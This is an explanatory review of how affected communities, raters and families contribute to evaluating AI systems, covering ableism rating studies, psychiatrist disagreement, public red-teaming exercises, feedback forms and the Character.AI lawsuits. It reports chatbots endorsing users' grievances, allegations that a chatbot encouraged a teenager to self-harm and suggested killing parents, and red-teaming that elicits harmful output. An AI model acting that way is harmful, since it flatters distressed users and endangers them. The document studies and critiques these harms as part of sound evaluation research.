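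In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to an unrelated person's biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the results at first and questioned the biography only after facilitators asked them several times to look more closely.

Rezk and colleagues think the neural ranker's earlier success had made people trust it. That is plausible, but they did not give the same task to people who had not seen the earlier results, or to specialists, who might also have missed the biography. Either way, an evaluator should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works. Generative AI may make the problem worse, since its errors often come in fluent, confident prose.

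The participants also wanted to be able to correct the problems they found. One search task let them filter results by country and automatically balance which groups appeared. One participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier", and others asked where the articles had come from. Auditors who can see only the output may notice a problem but not be able to tell whether it comes from the data, the model or the interface.

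### Auditors who share a community

Some audits recruit people because of the community they belong to. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* and *Queering the Audits* both concern communities whose members may notice harms that outsiders overlook, but the two papers asked their participants for different things.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes four one-hour workshops with 22 participants at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, Hawai'i, one of which has a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. Facilitators introduced generative AI, its biases and the purpose of auditing. The educators then designed tools they would find useful for spotting problematic output, making quick prototypes in two workshops and storyboards in the other two. A teacher in the immersion programme could recognise a clumsy or disrespectful use of Hawaiian that an auditor who does not speak the language would miss.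 Asking her to design the tool gives her some say in what it checks for, but an hour is little time to learn what an audit is and devise a way to do one.

*Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which 16 people recruited at a conference examined AI harms to queer communities. All of them had technical backgrounds in AI, and they spent 30 minutes analysing types of system rather than particular products. Their training probably made the task easier to explain, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much their findings drew on experience rather than technical knowledge. The paper presents the workshop as a proof of concept and acknowledges that, without a comparison, it cannot show that the method finds harms that technical audits miss.

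That comparison would not be hard to design. A technical team and a group of affected people could separately audit the same chatbot for the same length of time. Reviewers who did not know which group had reported a problem could then judge whether it was real. The useful result would be the number of confirmed problems that only the affected group found.

### Survivors and Chayn

Testing a system can distress the people who take part, particularly if the system deals with violence or abuse. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, designs its services around the effects trauma can have on the people who use them. Its trauma-informed principles include safety, privacy, agency and power-sharing.

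An early failure made the charity cautious about chatbots. In 2017 it released Little Window, which answered questions and directed people to information on its website. According to *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026), Chayn withdrew the chatbot in April 2020 after reviewing its conversations. Many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, despite notices telling them otherwise. A panel reading those notices calmly before release might well have found them clear, but people in distress may read them differently, so evaluators also need to look at real use.

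In 2024 and 2025 the charity Chayn worked with researchers and practitioners on a framework for tools that use language models, through roundtables, interviews and other discussions. It has since published the framework as a guide for other organisations. Chayn applied the framework to Survivor AI, a tool released in 2025 that helps people write to online platforms to demand the removal of intimate images shared without their consent. The tool is not conversational, and it explains to users which steps use a language model.

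In a presentation on Chayn's work, Blum Dumontet (2026) quotes requests from the charity's community. One person could not afford a lawyer and wanted someone to check an email explaining the case. Another did not know how to answer frightening emails from a man's lawyer. Blum Dumontet describes a discreet tool, designed with lawyers, that lets survivors control what they share and how they use the letters.

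*Safety is a Process, not a Score* (Khor, 2025) describes an evaluation method developed with survivors of gender-based violence and tried on a public-facing generative AI tool, possibly Survivor AI. The method combines a safety rubric, a procedure for describing risks in words, and test sessions that participants lead. Rossi and colleagues also list Ashley Khor as a co-author of Chayn's framework.

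Letting participants lead gives them some control over what they encounter, which matters if a test prompt might resemble something that happened to them. It also lets them try situations that a developer would not think of. For instance, a survivor might check whether a draft letter reveals which town she has moved to, because the person who posted the images may see the letter.

The measures of success also change. A commercial chatbot's developer may welcome long and frequent conversations, but Rossi and colleagues argue that reducing emotional dependence can be a better goal in a service for survivors. Khor similarly objects to safety metrics that ignore the setting. But without any counts, Chayn could not easily tell whether a new version of the tool was safer than the last. Survivors could decide which faults matter most, and the evaluator could then count how often each occurs, for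 example how many draft letters include a detail the user asked to leave out.

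## Rating studies and disagreement between experts

Counting the faulty outputs of a system requires someone to judge each output, and rating studies test how much that judgment depends on who makes it. Researchers ask people with and without a certain experience to rate the same outputs on the same scale, then compare their scores. For example, fifty people who have faced eviction and fifty who have not could each score a chatbot's advice to tenants from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful).

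Since everyone reads the same advice, a consistent gap between the groups' ratings has to come from differences between the raters. Experience of eviction may not be the cause, because people who have faced eviction may also be younger or poorer than the other raters. The gap also doesn't show which group is right. To determine that, researchers need an answer they can check separately, such as whether a tenant who followed the advice would have met the court's deadline. They can't check whether a remark is insulting in the same way, and the reaction of the people it targets is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

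### Disabled and non-disabled raters

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, applied this design to ableism (prejudice against disabled people). They collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through Prolific. Each person rated up to ten comments for toxicity and for ableism on a scale from 1 to 10.

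| What people rated | Disabled raters (mean) | Non-disabled raters (mean) | Effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 | 0.24 |
| Ableism of the ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 | 0.28 |
| Toxicity of the other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 | No significant difference |
| Ableism of the other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 | No significant difference |

By convention, an *r* of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, so the gap of about one point is real but modest. Non-disabled people recognised most of the harm too. The scores for the other comments suggest that the disabled raters were not simply harsher about everything, although 25 comments is a small sample.

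The choice of comments may have widened the gap. Phutane and colleagues found many of them by searching for posts in which disabled people had called a remark ableist, so those remarks had already offended at least one disabled person. The scores for individual comments are rough because each comment had, on average, six or seven disabled raters and only about three non-disabled ones.

Some of the raters also explained their scores, and an evaluator can learn more from the explanations than from a one-point gap in scores. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. A disabled rater pointed out that many people who are legally blind have some sight. A sighted evaluator can check that fact and use it to correct a test. The language model Claude's explanation of the same comment was only that the comment showed a misunderstanding of disability.

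### How AI systems scored the comments in 2024

Phutane and colleagues gave the same comments to three toxicity classifiers, which platforms use to detect abuse, and to four language models. The table shows the toxicity score each system gave the ableist comments, which disabled raters scored at 7.07.

| System | Mean toxicity score | Size of the gap from disabled raters (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (classifier) | 3.34 | 1.00 |
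| Azure AI Content Safety (classifier) | 3.39 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 4.03 | 0.67 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | No significant difference |

The classifiers' gaps are probably somewhat inflated. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic the comment is. Perspective's published effect size, 1.004, is slightly above 1, the maximum for *r*, so it is safest to read it as "very large".

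A system can match a group's average rating without ranking comments as the group does. GPT-4's mean toxicity rating was much closer to the disabled raters' than Perspective's was, but the two systems were equally poor at reproducing disabled people's ranking of the comments by toxicity (a correlation of 0.36 for each, where 1 would be a perfect match). The models did particularly badly on insults that sound like praise. Disabled raters gave a toxicity rating of 8.40 to a comment congratulating a blind person on her fashion sense "even though you can't see", while Gemini gave it 2.60.

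These scores describe the systems as they were in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The human ratings should stay useful longer, and an evaluator could use them to test a current model.

### Disabled raters in India and the United States

Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, took 100 of the comments to 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, this time with a scale from 0 to 10. They also tested four American and four Indian language models. On the ableist comments, the mean ableism scores were:

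- 8.56 for the American models
- 6.97 for disabled people in India
- 6.47 for disabled people in the United States
- 6.10 for the Indian models

Compared with disabled people in India, the American models overrated the harm and the Indian models underrated it. Two of the Indian models, Nanda and Gajendra, came close to the Indian raters on ableism but gave lower scores for toxicity. The 2024 version of Gemini gave the ableist comments 5.49 for ableism, well below the score from disabled Americans, while its successor gave 9.32, well above it. The scale and the set of comments had changed slightly, but not enough to explain the difference, so an evaluator can't assume that a finding about one version holds for the next.

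The two groups of disabled people had similar averages but disagreed sharply about some comments:

| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.8 | 5.78 |

American raters thought the question about a partner was rude but could apply to anyone, while Indian raters described the fear that a partner stays out of pity. Indian raters tended to consider what the speaker meant and took the two compliments as encouragement, while American raters found them condescending. A company that tuned a filter to disabled Americans would therefore remove remarks that many disabled Indians welcome and leave up one that hurts them. It is unclear how much of the difference concerns disability,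 because the study had no non-disabled raters in India, and Indians in general may be more tolerant of personal remarks.

Indian raters gave similar scores to the comments in English and in Hindi, but the American models gave lower toxicity scores in Hindi. Their average score for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 to 3.17 after translation, a difference that an English-only test would have missed.

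Group membership is also an imperfect guide to a rater's opinions. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) studied speech about autistic people and measured raters' autistic traits separately from their attitudes to autism, so that researchers can ask whether two raters differ because one is autistic or because one is more accepting of autistic people. Two autistic graduate students helped establish the correct labels. The four small models in the study relied on keywords and often flagged "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people used it about themselves, whereas human raters considered who was speaking and why. But the researchers kept only the 283 sentences with full agreement, so the reference set leaves out sentences that autistic people themselves might dispute.

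### Whether experience makes people better judges

In the ableism studies, people with lived experience made different judgements from people without it. If experience is a form of knowledge, as Kahn and Kohli argue, it might also make some judgements more accurate. Testing that requires a task with a right answer.

Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked 252 participants in the UK to judge whether health advice was written by a person or an AI. Each participant read three replies to medical questions about either diabetes or back pain. The human replies came from verified medical professionals on Reddit, and the AI replies came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared.

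The experiment tested lived experience and training separately. About half the participants had the condition in question or lived with someone who did, and so fit Kahn and Kohli's definition of an experiential expert. Half of each group received training, in which they practised on other replies, learned whether they were right, and saw notes on telltale signs such as repetition.

Neither experience, training nor the combination of the two improved participants' ability to tell AI replies from human ones. Their scores differed only by topic, averaging 2.02 out of 3 for back pain and 1.42 for diabetes, where guessing would give 1.5. Many participants took emotion and a personal tone as signs of a human author, but they were misled because the AI's replies about diabetes happened to have more of both.

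This is evidence against using patients to detect AI-written posts, but it is weak evidence about the value of their experience for other tasks. Living with diabetes teaches someone what happens when she skips a meal, but it doesn't teach her how a language model writes. She might well be better than an outsider at noticing that a diet plan is impossible to follow on night shifts, but the experiment didn't test that. With only three judgements per person, the study could also have missed a small benefit. It used three questions about each condition, so the difference between topics may reflect those questions rather than diabetes and back pain in general.

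Other research suggests ways for rating studies to draw more on participants' experience. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, people who had lived through suicidal feelings, partner violence or substance misuse read chatbot replies to short accounts based on their own disclosures. They judged how accurately the reply captured their experience and whether its suggestions were relevant. Unlike someone rating a stranger's post, each participant knew the facts behind their case better than anyone else.

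Experience doesn't always make people more critical of AI. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated language models' answers above those of human therapists, though they doubted how well the answers would work. Those with more than ten years' experience of therapy rated one of the models, Llama, more positively. An evaluator who expects experienced raters to find more faults could therefore mistake a favourable judgement for inattention.

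### What an average hides

Once the ratings are in, evaluators usually average them. Suppose that 20 people score the harm in a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5. Two people give it 5 and the other 18 give it 2:

(2 × 5 + 18 × 2) ÷ 20 = 46 ÷ 20 = 2.3

Another answer that 14 people score at 2 and six people score at 3 also averages 2.3, although nobody thinks it does serious harm. The mean can't distinguish the two answers, and a majority vote would discard the two high scores.

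Suppose the first answer directs homeless people to a shelter with steps at the entrance, and the two raters who gave it 5 are the only wheelchair users. The mean rating is 5 for wheelchair users and 2 for everyone else, and reporting the two means separately lets the developer see what to fix.

Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve the problem, because the average can still mostly reflect the majority's views. Roughly one person in six worldwide has a significant disability. If a panel had the same proportion of disabled raters, the toxicity scores from the first ableism study would average about 6.2, close to the non-disabled raters' 6.01 and well below the disabled raters' 7.07.

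Two wheelchair users are too few to represent wheelchair users in general, so an evaluator who reports groups separately should publish the number of raters in each group and the spread of their scores, and recruit more people from the smaller group if the answer matters. Comparing many groups also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 comparisons will show a difference by chance when no real differences exist. The evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the groups before seeing any scores, and the expertise map is a good source of groups.

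Even a single group's average can mislead. If equal numbers of disabled people from India and the United States had rated the question about a partner's love, their combined average would have been 4.4, which does not represent the raters from either country well.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Disagreement between groups would be easier to handle if the members of each group agreed with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026) tested whether three psychiatrists agreed when rating AI responses. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or an eating disorder. Each psychiatrist rated all 360 responses, for a total of 1,080 ratings. Each rating consisted of eight scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as empathy, correctness and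 the likelihood of harm.

The psychiatrists agreed poorly, even though they had detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute practice session. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities and was 0.27 overall, so nearly three quarters of the overall variation came from the raters or from error.

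The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what a chatbot can do. One psychiatrist (A) gave an average rating of 3.82 and another (C) gave 2.13, a difference of 1.69 points. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including nearly all of those that A gave a 4.

Interviews after the ratings suggested a reason. C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, on the grounds that a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or who they could turn to for help. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. More generally, A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, C looked for attention to the user's culture, and the third psychiatrist (B) cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B worried about a "safe" response so cold that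 the user closes the chat and never tries again.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different but defensible clinical views, and that an average of their scores represents none of them. If psychiatrist A gives a score of 4 and psychiatrist C gives a 2, the mean is 3, which neither would defend.

That explanation fits the boundaries scores well, but the study had only three raters, and none of them rated the same response twice, so it can't show how much each psychiatrist's own scores would vary from day to day. Experts' accounts of their reasons may also be incomplete. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The model may have used the criteria badly, or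 the experts, who wrote them after scoring, may have been rationalising.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because it might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. Some teams accept that risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated 90 conversations, three per conversation, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30. All six worked for the same company, so they may also have shared an approach from the start. High agreement among them would show that they can apply one standard consistently, but not that other clinicians would accept it.

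Asking two separate questions could probably remove some of the disagreement about boundaries. A and C would almost certainly agree on whether a response tells the user that she is talking to an AI, since that is a matter of fact, but whether it should do so every time is a matter of clinical judgement. An evaluator could then report a reliable count for the first question and genuine disagreement on the second.

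The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. On average, scores differed from the mean by about 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. That difference is modest, but it means the scores are least reliable where a mistake could be fatal. Jafari and colleagues suggest closer human review of responses that raters strongly disagree about.

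### Clinically trained and lay raters

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared people with and without clinical training. The researchers had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour in the replies. If someone writes that her sister skipped her birthday dinner out of spite, a reply can soothe her ("That must have hurt"), reframe the event ("Could she have been ill?"), or endorse her interpretation ("She's always been selfish"), which may harden it. Friend-style and therapist-style replies both soothed more than the default ones. Compared with the default, friend-style replies also endorsed the writer's interpretation more, while therapist-style replies endorsed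 it less.

Two people from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public then looked for these behaviours in a sample of the replies. The clinically trained pair agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay raters, by majority vote, caught 18 of them. The lay raters did better with soothing, catching 86% of the instances. They also rated the three styles as about equally helpful: 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A company that relied on these ratings would not have noticed that one style agreed with users' grievances more than the others.

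It is much harder to establish what the clinically trained raters missed, because the study used their judgement as the correct answer. When both trained raters judged that a particular kind of endorsement was absent, the majority of lay raters saw it in about 14% of cases. The study counts these as mistakes by the lay raters, but some could be endorsements that the trained raters overlooked. The two trained raters agreed only weakly with each other about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fairer test would have a third party examine every disputed reply without knowing which group had flagged it.

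Unlike the trained pair, the lay raters judged how helpful and desirable the replies seemed, but they were reading replies to strangers' problems. The person whose sister missed the dinner would take "could she have been ill?" as an insult rather than a fresh thought, because her sister had posted photographs from a party that evening. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes right, but only someone who knows the facts can tell when.

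Two language models matched the trained pair's average scores for endorsement better than the lay raters did. Such a model could apply the clinical standard to thousands of replies, but it would reproduce the clinicians' point of view and could not replace the users'.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

Suppose a woman tells a support chatbot that a friend hasn't answered her messages for three days and must despise her. The chatbot replies warmly that she deserves better and that the friend has shown her true colours. Twenty users give the reply an average of 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Three clinicians each give it 2 out of 5 for safety, because it treats her guess as a fact and could lead her to lose the friendship. An evaluator has at least four options for handling these ratings.

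One option is to **defer by topic**, so that users decide whether the reply is comforting and clinicians decide whether it is safe. This suits questions that separate cleanly, as they did in Togo, where villagers knew about gossip and specialists knew about data analysis. Here it would give a clear result, that the reply is comforting but unsafe. But users know something about safety too. Some may have received a cautious reply on a bad night and stopped asking for help, which is the outcome psychiatrist B feared. Deferring to clinicians also works only if they agree. They do in this case, but A, B and C often would not have agreed.

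If evaluators **combine the scores**, the result depends heavily on how they do it. Pooling all 23 people's scores gives 4.1, because there are more users than clinicians, while weighting the two groups equally gives 3.2. Either figure makes the reply look acceptable and hides the clinicians' objection, and both methods add helpfulness to safety as if they were the same quantity. A stricter rule would fail any reply that either group scores below 3. This reply would fail, but under such a rule the harshest rater would decide the outcome. If Jafari and colleagues had applied it to each psychiatrist's boundaries scores, psychiatrist C alone would have failed 92% of the responses.

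A more honest option is to **report both** ratings, 4.4 for helpfulness from 20 users and 2 for safety from three clinicians, with their reasons. Readers can then see that users like the reply and that clinicians object to its verdict on the friend. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts also state their clinical approach before rating, which would help readers understand a low score. But the developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say, and may advertise the 4.4 and leave out the 2.

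The remaining option is to **let a named body decide**, such as a panel of users and clinicians that publishes its reasons and any dissent. The panel's membership will influence the result, since clinicians alone would probably reject the reply and satisfied users alone would probably keep it. The evaluator should therefore announce the panel's members and voting procedure before anyone sees the scores.

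Unlike a formula, such a body can also ask the developer for a better reply, perhaps one that keeps the sympathy but drops the claim about the friend. The results from Chi and colleagues suggest that the new reply would be only slightly less helpful to users, since therapist-style replies endorsed less than friend-style ones and lay raters found them almost as helpful. Both groups could then rate the new version. If they still disagreed, the panel would have to choose between preventing an uncertain harm and keeping a comfort that users say they value. The harm is uncertain because Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone to find out whether endorsement had damaged a friendship.

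For most evaluations, it is sensible to report both groups' scores and name the deciding body in advance. Deferring to the experts on each topic is enough for questions of fact on which those experts agree. Evaluators can safely combine scores only after comparing the groups and finding that they agree, and the combined score then adds little except convenience.

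## How the needed expertise changes before and after release

An expertise map goes out of date. Kahn and Kohli mention in a single sentence that an evaluation may need different experts before and after release, "requiring periodic re-evaluation". They don't explain what changes or how an evaluator would know when to recheck the map.

The biggest change is what people can know. Before release, nobody has lived with the system, so people reason from similar experiences. Someone who has texted a crisis line can predict that a chatbot's slow reply at two in the morning will feel like being ignored. After release, a user can report what the chatbot told her and what she did next. Her brother may have noticed that she stopped coming down to dinner. A classmate who never tried the chatbot can explain why he didn't.

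People who see a harm may not know what caused it. The brother knows that his sister withdrew after she started using the chatbot, but she may have been using it because she was already unhappy. Evaluators therefore still need domain experts after release, but different ones, such as someone who can tell a real rise in harm from a rise in complaints.

### Four stages of an invented chatbot

Suppose a charity counsels students aged 16 to 18 and plans to offer them a chatbot they can message at night, when its counsellors are off duty. The charity rents the chatbot's language model from a company, which can replace the model with a newer version.

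| Stage | Whose knowledge the evaluation needs | What they can answer | What should trigger a new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Students who have used helplines or other chatbots; counsellors | What has made students stop asking for help before? | The charity changes the purpose or the users, for instance by lowering the minimum age to 14 |
| Testing | Students and counsellors who try to make it fail; people who know local services | Which replies are dangerous, insulting or impossible to act on? | Testers find a harm that no question on the map covers |
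| Launch | Users; students who quit or refused; families; teachers | What did it say, and what changed afterwards? | A serious incident, a cluster of similar reports, or use by people nobody expected |
| Model update | Long-standing users; new users; engineers who know what changed | What is different, and for whom? | The update itself, or a failed test that the old version passed |

Some changes happen too gradually to set off any of these triggers. Students might slowly shift from asking the chatbot about exam stress to asking about medication, without any one conversation looking unusual. The charity should therefore also review the map at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, and name a person responsible for the review.

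### Design: turning worries into measurements

At the design stage, people have worries rather than evidence. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* proposes a way to turn these worries into constructs, which are clearly defined properties, behaviours or outcomes that an evaluation can measure.

The team first collects information about the setting, including who is involved, what the system is for, and the rules and pressures people work under. It then asks stakeholders what matters to them, groups the answers, and defines a construct for each group of answers. It also describes how the system's behaviour might lead to the outcome people fear or hope for. The team records the results and what remains uncertain in a document called a Context Brief. The brief also separates questions the team can answer by testing the model alone from those that require watching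 people use it.

For the charity's chatbot, part of the brief might look like this:

| Invented concern | Construct | Evidence from testing the model | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student: "It'll tell me to talk to my parents, and they're the problem" | Suitable referrals | How often it suggests someone else when the trouble is at home | Whether students contact that person |
| A counsellor: "They'll stop coming to see us" | Loss of human support | Whether it mentions the counselling service | Cancelled appointments before and after launch |
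| A parent: "She'll be up all night with it" | Lost sleep | Whether it encourages a tired student to keep talking | Times of use, and students' own accounts of their sleep |

Describing how behaviour leads to an outcome shows the evaluator where to look. A student who feels better after a quick reply from the chatbot might cancel an appointment two weeks away and have nobody to turn to when the relief wears off. The evaluator might find evidence of this in the charity's appointment book, but would not find it by testing the chatbot's replies.

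The paper illustrates the method with a hypothetical rail company that wants software to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. A manager asks whether employees will rely on the tool too much, and this question becomes the construct "over-reliance". The questions in the brief are then how often recruiters override the rankings and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application.

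The example also shows how the method can leave people out. It names job applicants as an affected group, and its stated outcomes include a clear account of what matters to them, but the interviews it describes are with recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders. If applicants had been interviewed, they might have asked whether a person would read their applications.

The paper acknowledges that an invented case cannot replace observation and calls for trials in real organisations. The method also depends on reasonably accurate records of how an organisation works, which many organisations lack. The method is a sensible way to plan evaluations, but nobody has yet shown that it improves them.

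### Testing: inviting the public to find faults

Once a working version of a system exists, testers can red-team it, which means trying to get harmful or otherwise unacceptable output from it. Companies usually do this with their own staff or hired specialists, while public red-teaming lets outsiders take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three large exercises from late 2024.

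The first was part of a pilot by NIST, the US standards agency. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in scenarios that NIST's programme had chosen. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers.

The second exercise took place at a security conference, and its testers came from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They attacked office software in two teams, looking for output that fell under any of six risk categories from an existing framework. They also assessed how useful the framework was.

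The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Partner institutes developed the method, and the results supplied data for new benchmarks.

Participants could therefore decide how to attack a model, but in the two American exercises the organisers had already decided what counted as a failure. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that companies' own red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. Involving the public does not solve that problem if participants have to work from a list of harms that someone else wrote.

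The recruitment also favoured people with particular skills. The call for the first exercise was open to all adults but specifically invited groups such as AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and policymakers. Choosing the next team by score selected people who were good at breaking models. They may not be the people most affected when a model breaks. The age limit would have excluded the charity's 16- and 17-year-olds. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results, but their short paper does not compare the public's findings with what a company's own team would have found.

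Other researchers have recruited testers for their lived experience. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studied how 20 South Koreans who had faced stereotypes for graduating from universities outside Seoul turned those experiences into strategies for drawing out harmful output. For example, a graduate who has heard an insult phrased politely at job interviews might think to test for that phrasing, while an outsider would try only the crude version.

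The study also examined the psychological costs and benefits of testing, because testers repeatedly read harmful statements about people like themselves. The charity would face the same problem if it asked students who had been through a crisis to test its chatbot. These students could write the test messages, since they know how a student in trouble might hint at it without saying so. Counsellors could read the chatbot's replies first and pass on only those that needed the students' judgement.

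### Launch: what feedback forms collect

A launch can reveal harms that are too rare for a panel to find. Suppose 5,000 students use the chatbot and it seriously harms one in a thousand of them. A panel of 12 randomly chosen students would have had about a 1% chance of including anyone who would be harmed. After launch, about five students will know about the harm from experience.

The charity will learn of it only if someone tells them. If every harmed student reported the problem, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance would fall to:

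1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The design of the feedback channel therefore matters a great deal. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd et al., 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on those features. The other 32 typically had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of possible problems or a comment box.

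The lists always covered output quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put those options where users would have to search for them. Most products did not explain what would happen to the feedback or who would see it, and a student who thinks her school might read her complaint has good reason not to send it.

Frik and colleagues then designed a feedback form and tried it with 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70, who imagined running into problems. Some who had a serious problem to report skipped the thumbs at first because they saw them as a way to vote, not to warn of a problem. Participants also tended to think "unsafe" referred to physical danger. The researchers recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option. The tests involved shopping tools and imagined problems, so the results give little indication of what a distressed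 teenager would do.

### Whom the forms miss

*Constraining Participation* (2024), which analyzes ChatGPT's feedback features and draws on a survey, points out that people must use the chatbot before they can comment on it through features such as the thumbs-down button. These features encourage quick, individual responses and discourage people from giving feedback as a group. They may also appeal more to frequent users and to people who already know about AI.

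So the charity's form will probably miss students who deleted the chatbot after one bad reply or never trusted it. It will also miss parents and teachers. It may even miss a student who uses the chatbot every night, if the chatbot has convinced her that her friends are against her, because she has no complaint and her friends can't use the form.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system. Anyone in the affected population could submit a report, which can include users' relatives and other people who have never used the product. In one sample report, someone says a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. An administrator combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts when a pattern is serious enough.

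The proposal is partly modelled on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. When Covid-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis (heart muscle inflammation). Later analysis of many reports helped show that the raised risk was confined to younger men. Similarly, three parents might each assume that their own child is the exception, but the charity could see from their reports that all three children changed in the week after a model update. It would need to record the date, the student's age and the chatbot version with each report to notice this.

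Reports can also mislead, because some people are more likely than others to make them. If one school tells every family about the form and another tells nobody, the first will appear to have more problems. The charity could check by putting the same questions to a random sample of families at both schools. That sample would also include families with nothing to report, who don't file complaints.

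Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Until one exists, evaluators who want to hear from families and non-users will mostly have to seek them out through the same kinds of interviews and panels as before release, asking what has happened instead of what might happen.

### Families' knowledge in court: the Character.AI cases

Some families have instead presented what they knew in lawsuits. Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters, most of which other users had created. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his death resulted from extensive and intimate interactions with the chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

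*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes another family's allegation that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

No court decided whether these allegations were true. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records, reports that in May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

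In January 2026, the parties agreed in principle to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. The filings that Nolan describes contain no admission of liability.

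Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Three days later, Garcia's side ended the case permanently. By 25 October, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Evaluators can use what families say before a verdict, because some of their claims are easy to check. An evaluator only needs to open an account to find out whether an app verifies ages or offers a way to report a problem. It is much harder to establish whether the app caused a death. After the May 2025 ruling, both sides could demand evidence from each other, but the settlement ended the case before a court could weigh it.

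Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common a harm is. They tend to come from families with the gravest losses, and lawyers shape the account to fit a legal claim. Parents whose son has only become lonelier are unlikely to sue, so an evaluator who relied on lawsuits would rarely learn about milder harms. The evaluator would also learn about the worst harms late, because courts are slow. Almost two years passed between Garcia's complaint and the end of her case.

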